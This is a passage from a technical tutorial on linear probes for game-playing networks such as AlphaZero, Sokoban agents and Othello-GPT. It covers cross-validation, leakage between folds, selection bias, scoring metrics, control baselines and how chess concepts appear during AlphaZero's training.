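| AlphaZero | all 64 squares | 16,384 | 2 | 16,384 |
| Sokoban agent | one square | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| Sokoban agent | 3-by-3 patch of squares | 288 | 5 | 1,440 |
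| Sokoban agent | all 64 squares | 2,048 | 5 | 10,240 |
| Othello-GPT | one token | 512 | 3 per square | 1,536 per square |
| Karvonen's chess model | one token | 512 | 13 per square | 6,656 per square |
| Maia-2 | average of eight tokens | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 |

The whole-board probes for AlphaZero have a separate weight for every channel on every square. If a probe scores well, a weighted sum of the layer's activations can extract the concept. The information may be spread over the board in any arrangement, and the network may represent it differently on different squares.

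Bush and colleagues tested a narrower claim about their Sokoban agent, that a layer's activations at each square hold the agent's plans for that square. Each layer has 32 channels on an 8-by-8 grid that matches the puzzle. Their main probes receive only the 32 activations at one square and choose among the concept's five labels, and the same 160 weights apply to all 64 squares. A probe can therefore score well only if the agent stores the information at the right square and in the same form everywhere. Overfitting is also a much smaller risk, because each board provides 64 examples. The 106,600 training positions contain 6.8 million labelled squares, although many are nearly identical from one move to the next.

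They checked where the information was located by enlarging the probe's input. In the agent's second layer, going from one square to a 3-by-3 patch raised the F1 score for upward box pushes only from 0.91 to 0.93. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) For a probe on the raw puzzle, the same change raised the score from 0 to 0.40, so neighbouring squares contain useful clues, but the agent's activations at the central square already include most of what a probe can extract from them. The result was less clear in the first layer, where the score rose from 0.80 to 0.92. This suggests that some of the information was still in the neighbouring squares.

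Giving probes a larger input did not make up for a poorly matched concept. Bush and colleagues also gave probes the whole board to predict which action the agent would take one, two or up to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than probes given the raw puzzle. They concluded that the agent plans in terms of squares and does not represent which action it will take at each future step. Even with a complete map of the planned routes, a linear probe could not easily predict which route the agent will follow first.

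Researchers can also combine layers. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave each probe 192 numbers, which were one square's activations from all three layers of a similar agent. A good score then shows which square a plan is represented at, but not which layer holds it. For concepts about the whole board, they gave the probe 6,400 numbers from a single layer, so a good score identifies only the layer.

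A transformer's input is a sequence of pieces called tokens, and each layer outputs a list of activations, or vector, for each token. Othello-GPT's tokens are moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* predicts the state of all 64 squares from the vector for a single move, with separate weights for each square. Success means that the network has gathered the state of the whole board in that vector. Unlike the single-square Sokoban probes, it does not show that each square has its own location in the network.

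The meaning of "one token's vector" depends on how the network divides its input. In Karvonen's model, each token is one character of the written game. Maia-2 has eight tokens, each made from a feature map that covers the entire board, and Jiao and colleagues average the eight vectors before probing. Averaging can cancel out information if two tokens have opposite values, but Maia-2 also averages its tokens before choosing a move, so the probe's input after the last block resembles what the policy head receives. *Chessformer* (2026) instead makes each square of the chessboard a token, so a probe on one of its tokens would be closer to a single-square Sokoban probe than to a probe on Maia-2.

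A single-token probe can also miss information held elsewhere in the same layer. The chess transformer in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* has 79 tokens, but the logistic regressions receive only the one used to estimate the probability of the chosen move. A low score may mean that the layer has not moved the information to that token. The study also tried a small nonlinear network that receives all 79 tokens, but for knight outposts on ordinary chess positions its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 79.6% for logistic regression. Its input includes the token given to logistic regression, so missing information cannot explain the lower accuracy. The network first combines the 79 tokens using a single weight for each, and with so few labelled positions it may not have learned which token to weight most heavily.

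## Cross-validation and the scores a probe is given

A probe with thousands of weights can partly fit even random labels, so its score on the positions used to fit it is weak evidence about the network. Researchers therefore fit the probe to some of the positions and score its predictions on the rest. This score estimates how well the fitted probe would do on new positions of the same kind.

One split is enough when positions are plentiful, but when they are scarce, the score depends heavily on which ones are held back for testing. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) illustrate this with a constructed dataset of 120 examples, 20 of them positive. Holding back 15% leaves 18 test examples, about three of them positive. Over 20 random splits, accuracy ranges from 77.8% to 94.4%, and the best result comes from a test set with only one positive example.

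### K-fold cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation uses every position for testing without ever testing a probe on a position used to fit it:

1. Divide the positions into k parts of about equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Standardise the activations and fit a probe using only the other k − 1.
3. Use this probe to predict the labels in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with fresh weights until each fold has been set aside once.
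5. Average the k scores, or pool all the predictions and compute a single score.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, give a typical example from language models. They split 1,128 questions, 188 for each of six levels of difficulty, into six folds. They fitted each probe to 940 questions and tested it on the other 188. They also stratified the folds, so that each had nearly the same mix of labels, here about 31 questions per level. Stratifying matters most for rare concepts, because a fold might otherwise contain no positive examples.

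For Go, Tomlin and colleagues used ten folds, so their 30 keywords required 300 logistic regressions for each layer of each network. In general, F features, L layers and k folds require F × L × k regressions per network. A keyword's score at a given layer is the average over its ten probes.

Each probe is fitted to 90% of the data with ten folds but only half with two, and a probe fitted to half would probably do worse than one fitted to everything. Using more folds means fitting more probes, and Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten. The ten scores are not independent, because any two of the probes share eight of the nine folds they were fitted to. The spread of the scores shows how much the result varies from fold to fold, but dividing it by √10 does not give a reliable standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the average).

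McGrath and colleagues say they chose the penalty λ for their AlphaZero probes by "cross-validation", but they used a single split into three sets. For numeric concepts, they fitted a probe with each candidate λ to 100,000 training positions, compared the candidates on 30,000 validation positions, and scored the chosen one on 30,000 test positions. With this much data, rotating the folds would have added little, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 30,000 independent positions has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points.

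### Keeping each game in one fold

That calculation assumes that the positions are independent, but successive positions in a chess game differ by only one move, and a property such as the bishop pair can last for 30 moves. If random folds put move 20 in the training data and move 21 in the test data, a probe can get move 21 right by memorising details peculiar to that game. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test examples reaches the fitting procedure. Keeping all the positions from a game in the same fold prevents it.

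Another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples shows how large the effect could be. It has 600 brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people. Random folds give an accuracy of 97.0%, but holding out one whole person at a time gives 71.0%. They also provide a rough formula for how many independent examples a clustered dataset is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of examples, m the average number per group, and ρ the correlation between examples in the same group. For 10,000 positions taken from 200 games, 50 from each, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of examples is about 392.

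Leakage between folds can also have a small effect on the score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of several language models, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers, and fitted probes to tell their activations apart. Keeping all the examples for a question in the same fold lowered the AUC by less than 0.02 in every model. In a control experiment, random folds had put exact copies of the same activations in different folds. Keeping the copies together removed this leak, but the AUC remained at about 0.99 or above. The only way to know how much leakage contributes to a score is to split the data both at random and with related examples kept together.

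The game studies differ in how exposed they are:

- **Chess.** McGrath and colleagues did not keep games together. For numeric concepts, they drew 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, or 1.6 per game. If the games were equally long, about 63% of test positions would share a game with at least one training position. But if each game supplied about 80 distinct positions, only about one test position in 40 would be right next to a training position, so leakage was probably slight. It may be worse for the rarest yes-or-no concepts, for which the team ran short of positive examples and may have used long runs from the same game.
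- **Go.** Tomlin and colleagues do not say whether they kept games together. Their collection has about 48 comments per game, so with random folds a typical test position would have more than 40 others from its own game in the training data. A *ko* fight, a repeating sequence of captures, can last for many moves, and reviewers may mention it at several of them. Some of the keyword scores could therefore be too high.
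- **Hex and Sokoban.** The problem does not arise for Lovering and colleagues, who generated each board separately, or for Bush and colleagues, who kept the puzzles for fitting and testing apart. The Hex probes had about 2,000 boards for training and 500 for testing.

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero itself on at most 30 positions per game on average, because successive positions are strongly correlated and using all of them could increase overfitting.

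How the data should be split into folds depends on the claim. Splitting by game is enough for a claim about new games. A claim that a probe can judge an unfamiliar player's rating requires keeping all of each player's games in the same fold, because the probe might otherwise recognise players by their favourite openings. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, had this problem with whole networks. They trained 20 versions of a language model, each to hide one of five secret words, and their probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly. But activations from the same 20 models appeared across the folds, so they warn that the probes may not work on a newly trained model. The probes could have learned to recognise each model instead of the word it was hiding.

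### Choosing the best score

A second kind of optimism comes from reporting the highest of many scores. Each score is partly due to chance, and chance has probably raised the highest one. If three values of the penalty λ work equally well and their chance errors are independent, the best of the three scores will on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high. A researcher who picks λ by its score on the test fold and then reports that score therefore tends to overstate how well the probe works.

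Choosing which activations to use before cross-validating can inflate a probe's score far more. In Baygin and colleagues' most extreme example, each of 60 examples has a random label and 10,000 measurements of pure noise. Selecting the measurements that best match the labels across all 60 examples, then cross-validating, gives an accuracy of 93.3%, even though the measurements are unrelated to the labels. Repeating the selection within each training set lowers the accuracy to 51.7%. It would be the same mistake to select the few of AlphaZero's 16,384 activations that best match a concept before dividing the positions into folds.

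Probing studies more often select a layer. Tomlin and colleagues average the AUC over ten folds at each layer, then report the highest average. Lovering and colleagues report each concept's result at the layer with the highest test accuracy. Suppose a network has 20 layers, none of which contains information about the concept, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The best layer will score, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. With 500 test positions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the best layer would score about 54% on average. With 30,000 test positions, it would score about 50.5%.

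Errors in real layers' scores are correlated, because researchers test the layers on the same positions and each residual block passes on much of its input. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it from 1.9 standard errors to about 0.9. Selection also matters less when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because chance then rarely changes which layer scores highest. For Hex, with eight layers and about 500 test boards, the bias could be at most about three points, and averaging over three random seeds should make it smaller. That is too little to create a strong result, but it could affect a comparison between two concepts with similar scores.

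Nested cross-validation removes this bias by putting the selection inside the procedure being tested:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining positions into inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to compare every combination of layer and penalty.
3. Fit the best combination to all the positions outside the outer fold.
4. Score it once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and combine the scores.

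The positions in an outer fold play no part in choosing the settings that are tested on them. Positions from the same game must stay together in the inner folds too, or the inner comparison will favour settings that help the probe memorise games. With 20 layers and three penalties there are 60 combinations, so ten outer and five inner folds require 10 × (5 × 60 + 1) = 3,010 fits per concept, compared with 600 for ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. The selected layer may differ from one outer fold to the next. If layer 9 is selected in nine of the ten folds, the claim that the concept is clearest there is much safer than if the selected layers range from 4 to 15.

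Nested cross-validation is unnecessary if there is a large test set that isn't used to make any choices. McGrath and colleagues chose λ on the validation set, so this did not inflate their test scores. They also plotted the scores for every layer and checkpoint instead of reporting only the best, so readers can see whether a peak is clearly higher than the scores around it.

### What each score measures

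**Accuracy** is the share of predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand and works well when the classes are balanced, as in the AlphaZero study's yes-or-no concepts. Guessing then gives 50%, so McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy to make guessing equal to 0 and a perfect score equal to 1:

rescaled accuracy = 2 × accuracy − 1

A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

**r²**, the coefficient of determination, is for numeric concepts. It compares the probe's squared errors with those from always predicting the average:

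r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the true value for a position, ĉ the probe's estimate, and c̄ the average true value in the test set. Suppose the true material differences in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe estimates 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 2, while always predicting the average of 2 would give 8, so r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0. Karvonen's error of 150 rating points lacked this comparison with the average.

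McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy to compare yes-or-no concepts directly with numeric ones. Both scales have endpoints of 0 and 1, but the values in between may not be equivalent. A rescaled accuracy of 0.5 means that the probe gets three in four positions right, while an r² of 0.5 means that it removes half of the squared error. Comparing the shapes of two concepts' curves across layers is safer than concluding that the network encodes one concept better because its score is higher.

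**ROC AUC** measures how well a probe ranks positions, without requiring a cut-off between "yes" and "no". Suppose a probe gives two positive examples scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative examples scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive example scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, which suits the Go keywords because some are much rarer than others.

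**F1** looks at one class and ignores correct rejections:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

**Macro F1** is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. It suits problems with several classes of unequal size, such as the Sokoban labels, where most squares are labelled "never". A probe that always predicted "never" would score 0 on each of the four direction classes, so its macro F1 could not exceed 0.2.

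These scores can differ sharply when a concept is rare. Suppose it is present in 100 of 2,000 positions (5%). The first column of the table shows a probe that always predicts "no". The second shows a useful probe that detects 68 of the 100 positives and gives 76 false positives, with numbers from an example by Baygin and colleagues. The third shows the same probe on a balanced set of 100 positives and 100 negatives.

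| Score | Always "no", 5% positive | Useful probe, 5% positive | Useful probe, 50% positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% | 82.0% |
| 2 × accuracy − 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| ROC AUC | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| F1, concept present | 0 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The probe that has learned nothing has slightly higher accuracy than the useful one. Its rescaled accuracy is 0.90, because the formula gives guessing a score of 0 only when the classes are balanced. AUC and F1 both reveal its failure. When the concept is rare, more than half of the useful probe's positive predictions are false. This lowers its F1 from 0.79 to 0.56, but its AUC of 0.93 does not reflect the problem.

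### What a good score on new positions establishes

If a probe scores well under a clean split, its weighted sum works on new positions from the same source, which rules out memorisation. But the probe could still be detecting a substitute for the concept. A probe for *fuseki*, the Go term for the opening, would score equally well in every fold if it were detecting a nearly empty board instead. McGrath and colleagues make this point about their own test sets, which show that any such substitute carries over to new positions but not whether the network computes the concept itself.

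Test boards from the same source as the training boards can also closely resemble them. There are at most 176 ways to place a bridge on a 9-by-9 Hex board. If half of Lovering and colleagues' roughly 2,000 training boards contain one, each placement appears about six times on average. Nearly every bridge in the test set therefore has the same placement as one in the training set, but with different enemy pieces around it. To test whether a probe can recognise a bridge somewhere new, a researcher would have to leave some placements out of the training data.

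A seemingly trivial change in the test data can make a probe fail. Zolfaghari's probes separated the two versions of each language model almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. For four of the five models, the AUC was still above 0.99 on a different set of exam questions. On reworded versions of questions like the original ones, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing setup and may have trained the models for the rewording test with different settings, which could explain part of the drop. Still, cross-validation on the original questions could not have revealed the weakness, because every fold had the same style of wording. The equivalent test in chess is to fit a probe to ordinary games and score it on positions from another source, such as the shuffled starting positions of Chess960.

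## What a probe's score has to be compared with

By the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about a position than the input does. If the input already contains the full answer, it is unclear what a high probe score at layer 10 shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to the language network BERT. It assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations, so the original sentence could in principle be recovered from them. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on both, and its score would measure a property of the language rather than of BERT.

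Linear probes avoid this problem because they can't extract all the information present, so a probe can score differently on the input and on a layer even when both contain the full answer. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero's layers as making information available to an agent with limited computing power, here the probe.

But a probe can also score well because the concept was easy to read from the input, because any network with that architecture would have helped, or because the probe memorised its examples. Each explanation needs its own baseline. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers now agree that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control.

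### The raw board

The simplest baseline is the same kind of probe fitted to the network's input. It shows which concepts a weighted sum can predict from the input alone. The bishop pair can be predicted this way in almost every position. If every square on the grid for the player's own bishops has a weight of 1 and the bias is −1.5, two bishops score 0.5 and one bishop scores −0.5, so the probe is right except in rare positions with promoted bishops. A high score for the bishop pair in a later layer is therefore no evidence that the network computed anything.

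Concepts that depend on how pieces combine are different. Suppose a rook and the enemy king each stand on either the a-file or the b-file, with nothing between them. The rook attacks the king if they are on the same file. On the raw board, a linear probe can only add a contribution for the rook's file (r₁ or r₂) to one for the king's file (k₁ or k₂):

- attack: r₁ + k₁ + b and r₂ + k₂ + b
- no attack: r₁ + k₂ + b and r₂ + k₁ + b

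The scores of the two attacks add up to the same total as the scores of the two other positions, so no weights can make both attacks score above zero and both other positions below it. If a probe on a later layer can tell the attacks from the other positions, the network's layers must have combined the two pieces' locations.

A penalty on the weights can make the raw-board baseline misleadingly low. McGrath and colleagues counted material as 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. They could predict either side's total from AlphaZero's input, but could predict the difference between the two sides only after AlphaZero was trained. Both are exact weighted sums of the input, so a linear probe should be able to predict either one from the input alone.

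The L1 penalty probably explains why a probe on the input predicts one side's material better than the difference between the two sides' material. An exact formula for one side's material needs a weight for every square on which each kind of piece can stand, and these weights add up to 1,328. With the study's smallest λ, 0.003, the penalty is about 4. The difference needs weights for both sides' pieces, so its penalty is about 8. A probe that always predicts the average avoids the penalty, but its mean squared error equals the concept's variance. One side's material starts at 39 and can fall close to zero, so its variance is far above 4 and the exact formula gives a lower total loss. The two sides usually have nearly equal material, so the variance of the difference may well be below 8, in which case predicting the average gives the lower loss. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's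 later layers encode the difference compactly, so that the probe needs less total weight. Training therefore reduced the total weight needed to predict the difference, but a probe without a penalty could have computed it from the input alone.

### An untrained network

A probe on one of AlphaZero's layers can score higher than a probe on the raw board even if the network has learned nothing. The probe on the layer receives more than twice as many numbers, and even with random weights, each activation is a nonlinear mixture of several inputs. Some of these mixtures will be useful by chance. In the rook example, an activation equal to max(0, rook on a-file + king on a-file − 1) is 1 only if both pieces are on the a-file, and a probe can add this to its weighted sum. A random network is unlikely to contain exactly this activation, but it may contain many that partly resemble it.

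To measure what training contributed, researchers fit the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Studies that probe checkpoints from the start of training, as the AlphaZero study did, include this baseline automatically.

A linear probe can do much better than guessing even on an untrained network. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to Othello-GPT to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. In the third layer, where the probes did best, the error was 27.6% for an untrained network and 20.4% for the network trained on random games. Probes on the untrained network therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that probes on the trained network did.

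A linear probe on the untrained network does so well because even random layers pass on some information about which moves were played, and a weighted sum of the moves is enough to tell which squares are occupied. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour at random would have an error rate of about 23.5%. The error rate on the trained network, 20.4%, is only slightly better, so these probes found little information about colour. Without the baselines, an accuracy of almost 80% on a three-way question would have looked like strong evidence that the network tracks the board. Li and colleagues also tried small nonlinear probes, and the gap was much more convincing. The error rate stayed at about 26% on the untrained network but fell to 1.7% in the trained network's best layer.

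Probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property. Training had changed the network, since only the trained version could design high-scoring molecules that chemists could make, but the probes were insensitive to what it had learned.

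### Random targets

McGrath and colleagues also assigned each position a random number from a normal distribution and fitted probes to predict it. This tests whether a probe with so many weights could appear to succeed on any labels. A related method shuffles the real labels among the examples, which leaves each label as common as before. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes fitted to shuffled labels were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time on a yes-or-no task, compared with at least 99.97% for probes fitted to the real labels.

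If every position gets its own random label, a probe cannot do better than chance on new positions, however much it memorises. A score above chance therefore indicates a mistake, such as the same position appearing in both the training and test sets. Random labels are useful for checking the procedure, but scoring higher than they do is a very weak test for a concept. Almost any real property of a board would pass it, including properties that the network carries over unchanged from the input.

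### Control words

A probe might predict the Go study's keyword labels without detecting any Go concept, for example because reviewers write longer comments at some stages of the game. Tomlin and colleagues therefore fitted the same probes to 60 control words. Thirty were the most common words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and the other 30 were chosen to be about as frequent as the Go terms.

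The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from a random network with the same architecture (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. It does not measure the size of the difference, and it depends on how many results go into the test. For the control words, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of scores. With 30 pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If they used the same test for the random network, they must have counted several results for each Go term, perhaps from different folds, and these would not be independent. The direction of the difference from the random network is convincing, but the tiny p-value overstates the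 strength of the evidence.

Probes for the control word "opponents" reached an AUC of 0.85 on the imitation network and 0.89 on the reinforcement-learning network, where only one of the 30 Go terms, *pincer*, scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues think such control words are predictable because they are correlated with Go concepts. The word list omits apostrophes, so "opponents" also covers "opponent's". Reviewers may use it mostly when discussing particular kinds of position, such as an attack on the opponent's stones, but the study does not identify which kinds. Other control words, including "threat", "defending" and "attacking", are also plainly about the game.

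Some control words thus carry information about the position. This makes them a stricter baseline for the Go terms, which strengthens the overall result. But that result applies to the terms as a group. A single term with an AUC of 0.65 could score that high because of the same indirect correlations as a control word.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random targets cannot reveal memorisation when every test example is new. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this by attaching random labels to something that recurs. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. The tags have no grammatical meaning, but a probe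 can learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag, which also works on test sentences that contain the same words.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 95% on a concept and 92% on its control task, while another gets 88% and 60%. Their selectivities are 3 and 28 points. The 95% is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept, because that probe can learn an arbitrary labelling almost as well as the real one. The other probe learns arbitrary labels poorly, so its 88% probably depends on how the activations are organised. The first network may still represent the concept, but its probe would have scored highly even if it didn't.

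Hewitt and Liang found the same contrast. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's extra power barely improved its accuracy on the real task but made it much better at memorising. Reducing the hidden units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

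Selectivity can also change the result of a comparison with an untrained network. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer and on an untrained version of it had nearly the same accuracy, 96.6% and 96.3%, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the untrained network makes individual words easy to recognise, so its probe can rely on memorised words, while the probe on the trained layer has to rely more on grammar.

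Whole board positions rarely repeat, so a game study cannot copy this design directly. In their study of Hex, Lovering and colleagues kept the labels and scrambled the boards. They chose one random rearrangement of the cells and applied it to every board. The two pieces of a bridge might end up at opposite ends of the board, and every other bridge in the same original place would become the same scattered pair. The scrambled boards still contain the information about which ones originally had a bridge, but the new pattern means nothing in Hex. The researchers then passed these boards through the network, fitted new probes, and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from that of the original probes.

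On the raw board, this selectivity should be about zero, because moving a linear probe's weights to the new locations gives the same predictions. A gap in a later layer must therefore come from how the network processes the two kinds of board, but that difference might not be specific to the concept. Scrambled boards are unlike those in the network's training data, and a network that had learned only which cells are neighbours might process all normal patterns better than scrambled ones.

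Low selectivity is ambiguous too. Probes detected the two ladder patterns easily, but with low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have fewer possible arrangements because they occur along the edges of the board. A probe with few arrangements to memorise can also do well on the scrambled version, whether or not the network represents ladders.

**Controls for the stage of the game.** The bishop pair is more common early in a game, so a probe for it could score well by detecting only the stage of the game. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether an intermediate state leads to a solution, and states from early in a chain of reasoning do so more often. One control shuffles the real labels among states from the same point in the chain, which preserves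 the link between timing and success but breaks any link to the individual state. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In chess, a researcher could shuffle the bishop-pair labels among positions with the same number of pieces.

Pimentel and colleagues object that choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorisation is part of knowing a language. Strong chess players also memorise a lot, including whole opening sequences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that a network's activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. Its new type of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested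 the opposite.

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare a probe on the full activations with a probe on a reduced version of the same information. For language, they used each word without its sentence. BERT's activations predicted parts of speech better than this baseline did in only five of 11 languages, so most of what a probe finds in them about parts of speech is available from the word alone. The chess equivalent would be a probe that receives only the number of each kind of piece. For a concept such as king safety, the improvement over that probe would show how much the activations add to the piece counts.

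### Whether a baseline helps to identify important concepts

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that an untrained baseline was not helpful for Stockfish's neural network. They estimated the importance of six concepts by leaving each one out of the network's training data and measuring how much playing strength the network lost. The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and importance was 0.69, and subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered it to 0.64. The subtraction also raised the average error from 9.61 to 10.48 Elo points when they used the probe results to predict each concept's importance from the other five.

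Six concepts are too few to show that subtracting the baseline does harm. Guessing the average importance of the other five concepts would give an error of about 10.2 points, so neither version of the score was much use as a predictor. There is also little reason to expect the subtraction to help, because it estimates how much training improved access to a concept, and a concept such as who is ahead in material can be vital to play even if it was easy to read before training. The study is a good reason not to rank concepts' importance by baseline-corrected scores, but it does not undermine the use of the untrained network to test what training changed.

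### Choosing a baseline

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Is the concept easier to read from this layer than from the input? | The same probe on the raw board |
| Did training make it easier to read? | The same layer of an untrained network with the same architecture |
| Is the procedure leaking test information or producing scores from noise? | A separate random label for each position, or shuffled labels |
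| Do comments predict Go terms better than ordinary words? | Control words of similar frequency |
| Could the probe be memorising inputs that recur? | A control task with one random label for each recurring input |
| Does the network treat a Hex pattern differently from a meaningless arrangement of the same pieces? | Boards with every cell moved to a fixed random place |
| Is the probe detecting only the stage of the game? | Labels shuffled among positions at the same stage, or a probe given only piece counts |

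## Tracking chess concepts through AlphaZero's layers and training

The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues is the most extensive use so far of linear probes on a game-playing network. It appeared in 2021 and, in revised form, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2022. The team fitted a separate probe for each concept at each depth of the network, and repeated this for a series of checkpoints spread over a million training steps. With 209 concepts and 21 depths (the raw input and the outputs of 20 residual blocks), each checkpoint required 4,389 probes, not counting the extra fits for choosing the penalty.

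The scores for one concept form a grid of network depth against training time, which McGrath and colleagues call a "what-when-where plot". Two edges of the grid are baselines, since the scores at depth 0 come from the raw board and those at step 0 come from an untrained network. If a concept scores low along both edges and high elsewhere, training has made it easier to extract. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

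The 2022 version by McGrath and colleagues gives a rise in r² a precise meaning, using a measure called predictive V-information. This is the amount by which some data improve the predictions of an observer who can use only certain models. Suppose the observer can use only linear models, and squared error measures how bad a prediction is. Without the activations, the best prediction is always the average, and its error is the concept's variance, Var(c). With them, the best linear model has an error of (1 − r²)Var(c). The improvement is

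Var(c) − (1 − r²)Var(c) = r² Var(c)

Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can put information into a form that a linear model can use. The AlphaZero probes give only a lower bound on it, since the L1 penalty usually prevents them from reaching the best linear model.

### When concepts appear

Stockfish's total evaluation combines all its other terms, so it is among the most complex concepts in the study. Probes could barely predict it during the first 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after block 10, and stopped improving at about 128,000 steps. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is half what it would be if it always predicted the average.

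Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 training steps. In a typical grid, the score then climbs quickly with depth and levels off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by that block, and that later blocks select a move or compute features missing from the concept list. The plateau is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each block adds to the activations it receives, so information tends to remain unless a block overwrites it, and once a probe scores as high as its penalty allows, its score cannot reflect further computation of the concept.

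AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. At the start of training, the policy head gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. After 25,000 steps it began to favour the two most popular human choices, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, and it adopted the king's pawn move within about 10,000 steps. The combined probability of four standard replies to that move rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The exact timing depends on training settings, such as how often the system updated the network that generated its practice games, which was every 1,000 steps in this case.

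Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between successive checkpoints before seeing the other results. The network from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik thought had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement was in king safety. Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers matched the 64,000-step network against the 32,000-step one, and the 128,000-step network against the 64,000-step one, with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones in each match. The later network's advantage was slightly larger in the tactical openings, at 365 Elo points versus 343 in the first match and 152 versus 123 in the second. The difference in the first match is small enough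 to be chance, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

The team also retrained AlphaZero from different random weights and repeated the probes. The new grids were very similar to the old ones, but separate training runs could produce different play. In the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider Black's two main third moves, a knight move and a pawn move, about equally good. Two of four training runs gave the knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. The order in which concepts develop may therefore be more stable than the choice between two good moves.

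During training, AlphaZero's first-move preferences narrowed, whereas those in recorded human games broadened over time. AlphaZero started with even preferences, and their entropy (a measure of how evenly spread the choices are) fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. In human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn first, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.

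### Mate threats and looking ahead

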